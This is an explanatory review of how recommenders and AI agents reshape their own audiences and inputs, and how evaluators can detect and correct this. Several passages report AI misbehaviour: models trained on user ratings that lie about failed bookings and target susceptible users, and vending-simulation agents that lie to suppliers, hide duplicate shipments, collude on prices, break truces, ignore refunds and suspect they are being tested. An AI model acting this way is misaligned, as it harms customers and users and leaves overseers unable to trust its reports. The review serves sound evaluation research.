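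### How well offline scores predict online results

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) examines how well a fixed test predicts the performance of a recommender that keeps learning from ratings of its own recommendations. The researchers ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In those environments, each recommender trained on 100,000 ratings, then made recommendations to 200 users and retrained in each round until it reached 200,000 ratings. This takes about 500 rounds if the total includes the initial ratings. The researchers ran ten trials of each recommender.

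The two offline scores were RMSE (root mean squared error), which measures how far predicted ratings are from real ones, and nDCG, which measures whether the best items are near the top of the list. The online result was the average rating users gave to recommended items. Both offline scores predicted this rating in all six environments, but beyond a certain nDCG, further improvements raised it very little.

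This result supports static evaluation, though the set-up favoured it. The eleven recommenders include one that guesses at random and an "oracle" that has access to the true ratings. Almost any score will put these two at opposite ends, which raises the correlation without helping a developer choose between serious candidates. The researchers also drew the initial ratings uniformly from all pairs of users and items to avoid sampling bias. Real records mostly cover items that an earlier system showed to users, and Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on such records favours recommenders similar to that system.

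Some recommenders did much better or worse than their offline scores suggested. These four are from an environment where users grow fonder of topics they see often but get bored if a topic comes up too many times in a row:

| Recommender | In the fixed test | In the loop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopPop, which shows everyone the items with the highest average rating | nDCG close to random | Much better than random | It shifted users' tastes towards a few topics |
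| AutoRec, a neural network | Weak | Barely beat random at first, then soon matched the best | It learned quickly from ratings of its own recommendations |
| LLORMA, a form of matrix factorization | Fairly low nDCG | Strong from the first round | The test trained it on only 80,000 of the 100,000 ratings |
| CF-NADE, a neural network | nDCG similar to LLORMA's | Improved much more slowly | The changes in users' tastes worked against it |

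When the researchers kept tastes fixed, TopPop did no better than random and CF-NADE did much better than before. Changing tastes can therefore help one system and hurt another, so adding the same correction to every offline score won't fix the ranking.

With only 1,000 initial ratings, a Bayesian form of matrix factorization that had been among the best methods did worse than a simpler version. Choosing some recommendations at random made both versions more accurate over the whole catalogue, but raised users' ratings only for the Bayesian one. These low-data results come from a single trial, so the ranking of the two versions could easily change in another.

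### Correcting for what the system chose to show

A developer can try to remove the recommender's influence from its training data. A 2022 method by Krauth and colleagues relies on the fact that past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates of users' tastes. Given those estimates, the system can calculate the probability p that it would show a certain item to a certain user. If it shows the item, the resulting rating gets a weight of 1/p in training.

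Suppose the system shows a user dramas 90% of the time and science fiction 10% of the time. After 100 recommendations it has about 90 drama ratings, each with a weight of 1.11, and 10 science fiction ratings, each with a weight of 10. The weights in each group add up to about 100, so the model learns as if the system had shown the two genres equally often.

The weight is undefined when p is zero, which happens whenever a system never shows the same film to a user twice. In that case, the full method, CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), uses the rating from the earlier round when the film was still available. This assumes the user would respond to the film the same way in every round, which is false if the recommendations have changed the user's taste. The developer could add a model of how tastes change over time, but that model would have to be accurate. CAFL also requires every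 film to have some chance of being shown at some point, and a recommender that always shows its top choice may never give much of its catalogue that chance.

In a benchmark with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen ratings by about 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reached 1.896.

The same paper contains evidence that feedback does not always make recommendations more similar. To isolate the effect of the loop, the researchers compared each recommender with a copy trained with the same method on ratings of randomly chosen items. In an environment built from real film ratings, the recommender in the loop gave users more similar recommendations than the copy did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. The recommender in the loop gave users less similar recommendations than the copy in a version of Chaney and colleagues' own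 environment, where CAFL increased the similarity.

Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders with ideal recommendations. Even without feedback, a crude model can make users more alike than ideal recommendations would, because it represents each person with too few numbers to tell them apart. To attribute the effect to the feedback loop, an evaluator needs to compare the model with the same model run outside the loop.

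### Different winners in different runs

Averages over several runs can hide how much depends on luck. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. In each of 200 rounds, a matrix factorization model recommended one item to each user and was then retrained. It started with data on 800 of the 800,000 possible user-item pairs (0.1%). Burghardt and Lerman ran most settings ten times and compared each item's popularity halfway through.

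When the system always recommended the item it predicted the user was most likely to choose, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. The simplest version of the model shows why. It describes each user and each item by a single positive number, and its prediction is the product of the two, so every user gets the same ranking. The model first estimates the items' numbers from a handful of choices, so if an item's first few users happen to turn it down, it drops in everyone's list and gets few chances to recover.

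Occasionally recommending a random item made item popularity more consistent between runs and closer to users' real preferences. Users also accepted more recommendations overall, because better predictions gained more acceptances than the random recommendations lost.

In this simulation everyone saw every item by the last round, so early luck affected only how soon an item became popular. On a real platform nobody sees the whole catalogue, and the effects of early luck could last much longer. An evaluator who runs a loop once can't tell whether the result comes from the system or from the first few choices.

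### The diversity paradox over two years

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, based their simulation on real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The paradox is that recommenders sometimes make each person's consumption more varied while making the population's consumption less varied. This can happen when a site recommends the same bestseller to everyone and it is new to each of them.

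The study simulated eight recommenders over 24 months, retrained them every month and ran each configuration five times. The adoption rate η, set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, was the probability that a user followed a recommendation instead of choosing alone. The study measured concentration for each person and for the whole population with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items get equal shares and close to 1 if a few items get nearly everything.

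At the end of the 24 months, higher adoption on Amazon made individual shopping slightly more even with most recommenders, but purchases across the population became more concentrated. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the population's Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. With three of the eight recommenders, the average similarity between users more than doubled. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even, while similarity between users rose by at most 15%.

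Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each adoption rate over time and found that individual diversity fell month after month in both datasets. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from looking only at the end state.

This conclusion may go too far. They report the same decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. If people who ignore the recommender narrow their consumption just as much, the recommender isn't the cause. A more likely cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which takes 40% of a user's options from what that user consumed most in the past. The difference between adoption rates in the same month is then the better estimate of the recommender's effect, although they call that comparison illusory.

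The individual measure is also weak because it covers only the items a person has consumed, so someone who plays two artists equally often scores as perfectly diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the apparent gain from SpectralCF on Last.fm came from users spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played.

### Recommenders that work like language models

A traditional recommender scores every item in the catalogue. A generative one identifies an item by writing a short code one symbol at a time, much as a language model writes text. The first symbol picks out a broad region of the catalogue, and later symbols narrow it down.

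Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two recommenders of each kind over 15 rounds, retraining them after every round. In each round, every user saw five products and picked one. A language model played the users, and the researchers didn't calibrate its choices against real shoppers. They ran the simulation with 4,905 users of office products and 19,412 users of toys and games.

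| Recommender | Overlap between users' lists, office products, round 15 | Overlap, toys and games, round 15 | Gini coefficient of exposure, toys and games, round 1 → 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

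The overlap is again the Jaccard index. Two lists of five products have an index of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what users see. The results for office products support this, but the results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with the most overlap on toys, and both generative systems were already concentrating on a small set of toys in the first round. They changed less partly because they had less room to get worse. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the gap between 0.050 and 0.057 could easily be due to chance.

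The codes also showed narrowing that a count of products would miss. For office products, TIGER's ten most common first symbols accounted for 27.0% of its recommendations in the first round and 86.6% in the last. It still varied the later symbols, so users saw different products, but from fewer regions of the catalogue. Larger models narrowed less. After 15 rounds of toy recommendations, a OneRec model with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 possible third symbols, while one with 0.5 billion used 70.

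In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders in which a language model writes user profiles, invents extra training data or picks the recommendations itself. They divided later records from MovieLens, Amazon Books and Yelp into five periods and retrained after each one. In the default setting, the simulated users make no choices. The system recommends as many items as each person actually consumed in that period, and every recommended item counts as consumed. In a second setting, half the items come from the person's real records instead.

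In the default setting on MovieLens, the system whose language model picks the films became up to 6.19% worse at recommending what people actually watched. In the mixed setting, it improved by 23.74%. Park and colleagues also checked which film in a user's history received the most attention, an internal weight that gives some indication of what a model relies on. For 86% to 92% of users in the default setting, and 45% to 65% in the mixed setting, it was a film the system itself had added.

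They infer that real choices partly anchor the loop. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from weakening the loop. The mixed setting gives the model new information about each user, which should help even without feedback. It also adds half as many recommended films to the history, so the attention figure would fall by about half even if the model had no preference for its own recommendations.

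Some errors persisted without growing much. When a language model guessed MovieLens users' occupations for their profiles, it got 93% wrong, often labelling people as film critics. The error rate was about the same after five periods. The share of users it labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. But the systems' bias towards popular items, compared with what people really chose, kept increasing.

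### From a catalogue to free action

The experimental designs of recommender studies apply to agents better than their numerical results do. An evaluator can run several copies of the shop's agent from the same starting point, include a run in which the audience ignores the agent's posts, and give one copy feedback on someone else's posts instead of its own. These comparisons help separate the effect of the feedback loop from luck, changes that would have happened anyway, and the model's own tendencies.

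The timing differs because an agent that keeps notes can change without retraining. To match Chaney and colleagues' system that trained once, the evaluator would have to wipe the agent's context and notes after each round.

The correlation between offline and online scores is also harder to rely on for an agent that writes freely. The recommenders in that study trained on a random 6% of all possible pairs of users and items, but the agent has no catalogue to sample from, so a test can't cover its possible posts in the same way.

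CAFL has a similar problem. If a post has 50 words and the agent had a one in two chance of writing each of them, the probability of that exact post is about one in 10^15. Weighting the response to it by 10^15 would outweigh everything else. The evaluator could instead sort posts into a few kinds, such as those that do and don't claim scarcity, and estimate the probability of each kind by having the agent write many drafts. The correction then depends on followers responding similarly to all posts of one kind, and on their tastes staying the same.

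Random exploration is also riskier for agents than for recommenders. A random film recommendation wastes one suggestion, but a random action by an agent that can issue refunds or email customers may do real damage. Developers can reduce this risk by randomizing only among actions that a person has already approved. If an agent can only choose from such a list, for example from ten discount levels, it is similar enough to a recommender that developers can use most of these methods unchanged.

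## Telling a better agent from a changed population

Suppose the shop has 1,000 followers. Of these, 800 are collectors, who click on 5% of posts, and 200 are bargain hunters, who click on 30%, so an average post gets 100 clicks. After three months of urgent posts, 500 collectors have left and 500 bargain hunters have replaced them. An average post now gets 225 clicks. The agent's score has more than doubled, although neither group likes its posts any better than before.

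*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. It can be covariate shift, a change in who is in the audience, or concept shift, a change in what the same people respond to, as when a collector starts clicking on sales. Such shifts aren't always bad. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

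### A test for learners that should ignore the future

It might seem that a system trained only on immediate results has no reason to change its audience, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
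|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raises the reward in the current step by ½ and lowers it in the next by 1. An agent therefore averages 0 if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects.

The researchers gave the agent a discount factor of zero, so its training counted only the current reward. Such an agent should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is the bad outcome here because it means giving up some reward now to get an easier environment later, as a recommender might do by reshaping its users.

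Ordinary learners passed, but many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward. But the copying step selected learners by their results, which were better for learners that had cooperated earlier because they were now in a better environment. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent copying.

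Some learners failed even when copying took place after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection also picked up a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from it. Two further experiments separated these causes:

- They replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over several steps. Cooperation emerged only when it counted more than one step.
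- They tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer learner. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw the −½ for repeated defection and the 0 for repeated cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs it went on to cooperate most of the time. This required a contrived starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

A developer could create a similar outer loop by accident. Suppose a company trains its shop agents only on next-day clicks, but each month it keeps the versions with the most clicks and drops the rest. This favours versions that have made their followers easier to please, even if none was trained to do so. An evaluator therefore needs to know both each version's objective and how the developer chose between versions.

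### More shift at the same accuracy

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made readers more interested in that type, and readers returned more often if the top article matched their interests. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks, both with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy.

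With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and its interests changed more overall. The audience typically consisted of a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

The designers built these shifts into the simulation, so their existence isn't a finding, but the experiment also compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners from population-based training had changed the audience more than ordinary learners with the same accuracy, and below 60% they had changed it less. Evaluators could likewise compare agents with equal scores. If two agents both get 200 clicks per post, more of the clicks probably come from skill for the agent that changed its followers less.

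### Moving learners between environments

Context swapping is one way to remove the incentive. It rotates several learners through several copies of the environment. With 100 learners and 100 copies, each learner acts once in a copy and then moves to the next one. The reward for cooperating then goes to whichever learner takes the cooperator's place, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented every Q-learning failure.

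On the simulated news site, swapping agents between copies of the audience had no significant effect on how much population-based training changed the audience, and it made learning harder for the ordinary learners. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies become less alike over time, so what works in one may not work in another. This is a serious limitation because evaluators worry most about audiences that change. Swapping would probably also be less effective for shops that all use the same model, since each agent would take over followers whom an identical agent had prepared.

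Swapping audiences is still useful for measurement. If an agent's score drops with a fresh audience, its earlier gains probably came from changes in the old one. A cross-evaluation table extends this comparison to several agents.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it:

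1. The developer collects records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. A model learns to estimate each user's current preferences from their history and to predict their next choice from those preferences. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so the developer has to assume a rule that links them to choices.
3. The developer simulates the new recommender. The model predicts what the user would choose, adds that choice to the history and repeats.
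4. The developer compares the resulting preferences with those that would follow from a shift judged safe, and penalizes the difference when training the recommender.

Let x_t be the item a user chooses at step t, and u_t their preferences, both written as lists of numbers. The user's engagement is the product x_t · u_t. The distance from a safe shift is the average over simulated users of

Σ_t (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe),

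where u_t^safe is what the user's preferences would have been under the safe shift. Suppose a follower at first values a post about a sale at 1, and after two months with the agent values it at 5. If the safe option is no change at all, a sale post adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the distance.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe baselines, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" shifts that would occur if the user received random recommendations. They tested the method on simulated users who were more predictable, and so easier to engage, in some regions of preference space than in others. The table shows total engagement with the items users chose, as judged by three sets of preferences.

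| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system led users to choose items that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. A developer who measured only current engagement would still choose that system. The short-sighted system changed users in the same direction, though less.

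The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, a larger drop than the "slightly lower engagement" Carroll and colleagues describe. The sum is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalized systems were trained to maximize the three quantities it adds up.

Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real developer wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues both trained and evaluated an unpenalized long-horizon system with the learned user model, the system's estimated sum was 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true value 15.52. The estimates therefore ranked the two systems correctly but badly understated how far the worse one had moved its users, possibly because that system led users into states that were rare in the records.

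### Who decides which shifts are safe

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about an agent. Suppose the follower who now values sale posts at 5 would have valued them at 4 by December without the agent. Measured against natural shifts, the agent's effect is 1 instead of 4.

Random recommendations aren't neutral either. In the simulation, they moved users towards the region opposite the one the unpenalized recommenders favoured. For an agent that writes its own posts, it isn't clear what a random post would be. The alternative to the agent's posts could be no posts, the employee's posts, or whatever a competitor would show the same followers.

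In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that penalizing every unusual shift also blocks changes that people want. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. It could ask users for consent before showing them something likely to change their tastes. They acknowledge that a recommender might then manipulate the meta-preferences instead.

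Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) found flaws in natural shifts and in seven other ways to judge a system whose users change. In one example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob gives the first step a reward of −100, but after he changes he gives each step +100. If the assistant counts each reward as Bob feels it at the time, the total reward for influencing him turns positive at the third step. Looking only one step ahead would prevent this, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust later.

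Relying on natural preference shifts fails in another example. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. If left alone, he would never try it and would keep longing to be a poet. An assistant that serves the preferences he would naturally have would therefore push him into poetry and make him miserable.

The most cautious standard in the 2024 paper allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because his two selves disagree about everything else. This standard would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

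A formula probably won't settle which baseline is right, because part of the disagreement is about values. An evaluator can still choose several baselines before seeing the results and report the comparison with each. If an agent looks bad against all of them, it matters less which is right.

### Separating the agent's effect from the season's

Even with an agreed baseline, an evaluator watching a live system has to work out which changes it caused. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a method for this called CheckerBoard, designed for systems that sort cases into classes. A bank could use it as follows:

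1. The bank sorts applicants into income bands and approves alternate bands, ignoring its model's predictions.
2. After a set number of applications, it swaps the approved and rejected bands, and it keeps swapping at regular intervals.
3. It measures how each band's share of applications changes between the start and end of each interval.
4. A statistical test checks whether those changes depend on the decisions.

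If approval attracts similar applicants, a band should grow while the bank approves it and stop growing when the bank rejects it. A recession would also change who applies, but there is no reason to expect those changes to coincide with the bank's switches between approving and rejecting the band.

In simulations, CheckerBoard raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1%. In one set of runs, where the feedback made the targeted cases rarer, it detected the weakest feedback only 4% of the time. It detected feedback ten times stronger in half of the runs and feedback a hundred times stronger in all. On credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to one class, it detected no feedback. It can also mistake a gradual outside change for the model's effect if cases move from one band to another within an interval.

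An ordinary drift detector that monitored incoming data flagged model-caused drift more reliably than CheckerBoard in some settings, but it can't identify the cause. Another monitored the model's error rate and missed the drift in every simulation, because feedback can make a model more accurate.

CheckerBoard also works less well when the model makes many of the decisions, because the population may settle into a stable state. After that, there is no drift to detect, even if the model has changed the population a great deal, so an evaluator should start early. The method also requires deliberately making wrong decisions, which may be unacceptable for loans. The shop could more easily alternate between urgent and plain posts, though its followers' tastes might change too slowly to follow the schedule.

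*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, is more sceptical of drift detection in general. It argues that the drift a detector finds depends on which stretches of data it compares, and that in practice there is rarely a way to check whether the drift is real. If an average rises steadily from 0 to 10, comparing the first half of the data with the second suggests a change of only about 5. This is less of a problem for CheckerBoard because the tester knows when the decisions changed, but the tester must still choose an interval.

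### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An agent can also raise its score by finding people who are already easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the new version talked to more users and collected more ratings.

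Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a pleasant experience, which could improve their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

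In one experiment in a therapy setting, researchers made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen users would include about 20 of them. Even if the model harmed all 20, the rate of harm would be only 2%, and an improvement for other users could easily hide that harm in an average score.

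Standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the behaviour, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

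Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward it, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings but don't measure how often real users give them.

The following studies of real users support parts of this account, though none repeats the whole experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that developers trained to get more "Love" reactions. The version trained most aggressively for this got up to 28% more of them, but its helpfulness fell by 16%. It also began using a stylized "Bye!" more often, in 2.8% of turns, up from 0.7%. A milder version got 9.7% more reactions, and its helpfulness fell by 4%.

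A much larger case was OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the sycophancy along with other changes. OpenAI's small live trials before a release also look at these ratings, so the trials meant to catch such problems could also favor a more sycophantic model.

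In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting personal messages that the user then sends. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

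Real ratings therefore create an incentive for this behaviour, in Krueger and colleagues' sense of the term. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Experiments with people can measure the effects more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work, and tracks changes in what participants believe and do. To detect the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, a tester would need to measure both the frequency and the effectiveness of these tactics separately for susceptible users, and include enough of those users for reliable results.

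## Simulated markets and audiences that respond to the agent

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments could do little to the model except rate it. An agent that runs a business has many more ways to change its own situation. If it buys the wrong products, it has less cash for the next order, and if it cuts a price, a competitor may cut its price too. A business simulation lets a tester observe a simulated year of these effects in a few hours or days, without risking anyone's money.

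### How a simulated vending machine closes the loop

The best-known of these simulations comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent then goes through the same cycle many times:

1. It finds wholesalers with a web search and emails them. Overnight, another language model writes their replies, using real information about each supplier.
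2. It places an order. The simulation charges its account and delivers the goods a few days later.
3. It instructs a sub-agent, a second model with tools for the physical work, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
4. The simulation calculates the day's sales. The next morning the agent receives a list of what sold and any new email.

An early mistake can therefore limit what the agent can do months later. If it spends $450 on a drink that nobody buys, it has $50 left to correct the mistake and pays $2 of that every day.

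Sales follow a simple rule. For each product, GPT-4o produces three numbers: a reference price p₀, the base sales at that price, and an elasticity e, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Before other adjustments, the rule amounts to

sales = base sales × [1 + e(p − p₀)/p₀].

Suppose a can has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7 cans. The simulation then adjusts this number for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products in the machine, adds random noise, and caps sales at the number of cans in stock.

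Vending-Bench stores the three numbers and reuses them, so its customers have no memory. They buy less when today's price is high, but the rule doesn't reduce their purchases if the machine overcharged them last week. The agent's actions affect its later cash, stock and suppliers, but not its customers' trust. On the customer side, the benchmark is closer to the audience with fixed habits described earlier than to a fully closed loop.

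The original score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price, so an agent could spend cash on stock it never sold without losing points. In the highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. Among the ten runs of the two best models, only one ended with more than the initial $500 in cash, and it wasn't the one with the highest net worth.

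These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, but one failure still shows how a loop can go wrong. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't. The sub-agent couldn't stock the machine, so the model treated the business as failed and tried to close it. When the $2 fee kept appearing on its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Waiting a few days would have solved the original problem. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a full context window probably wasn't the cause.

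### A year with difficult suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent is told in its instructions that it will be "judged solely" on that.

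This fixes the problem with unsold stock but creates an end date. A sensible agent will run its stock down in the last weeks, and it loses nothing by cheating a supplier on day 364. A real owner who wants to be in business the following year would care about both the stock and the supplier.

As of late September 2026, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. GPT-6 Astra's average balance was about a quarter of that estimate.

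The balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false quote, so the lie got the agent a lower price. Both stayed in the agent's history as an example of a successful negotiation.

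Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This is a good standard for test designers to copy because it separates dishonesty from poor memory, but testers need the model's full context and reasoning to apply it, not just the emails.

Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers into its notes, where it could affect every later delivery.

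Lying wasn't necessary for a high score. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of the three. A developer who chose between these models by balance alone would pick the honest one by luck, with no way of knowing it was honest.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was being evaluated during its year running the vending machine. It recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

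The model was largely right, since Andon Labs' public description warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But a run in which the agent treats every email as a possible trick is poor evidence of how it would run a real shop. It is unclear how much money the suspicion cost. Andon Labs lists the earlier Fable 5.1 at $5,422, less than half of Claude Opus 5's score, so the Fable models may do badly at this task for other reasons too.

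### Competing agents in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. Each agent's environment therefore includes rivals that set their prices in response to that agent's prices.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July 2026 round. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Some other reports name the wrong winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished first with $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also presents that figure as a competition result. The figure is Opus 5's average from the solo test.

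The agents began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. According to Vending Times, Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals, such as dividing the products between the machines. TechRepublic reports that over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals.

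The agents could complain to the management, but every complaint received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. The round therefore shows how these models behave when nobody enforces the rules. Some real businesses don't enforce their rules either, but the results don't show how the models would have behaved if the management had fined somebody in the first week.

An invented example shows why such agreements break down. Two owners have machines side by side that sell the same can, which costs each owner $1. If both charge $2, each sells 10 cans a day and makes $10. If one charges $1.90, that owner sells 16 cans and makes $14.40, while the other sells 4 and makes $4. If both charge $1.90, they sell 10 each and make $9. On any given day, an owner makes more by cutting the price, whatever the rival does, but both make less when both cut than when neither does.

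Customers, by contrast, pay $40 a day for 20 cans while the agreement holds and $38 once both sides have broken it. Counting broken agreements is therefore an odd way to measure misconduct. An agent that breaks its word has deceived a rival, which is a bad sign if we want agents to keep their promises, but the agreement itself harmed customers, and the score leaves out that harm. An evaluator should record separately who proposed an agreement, who joined it, how long it lasted and what customers paid while it held.

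Refunds show a simpler kind of side effect. Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. This is consistent with the published rules, in which Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales but doesn't mention the agent's past treatment of customers. An evaluator who relied on the balance would never see this behaviour punished, however long the simulation ran.

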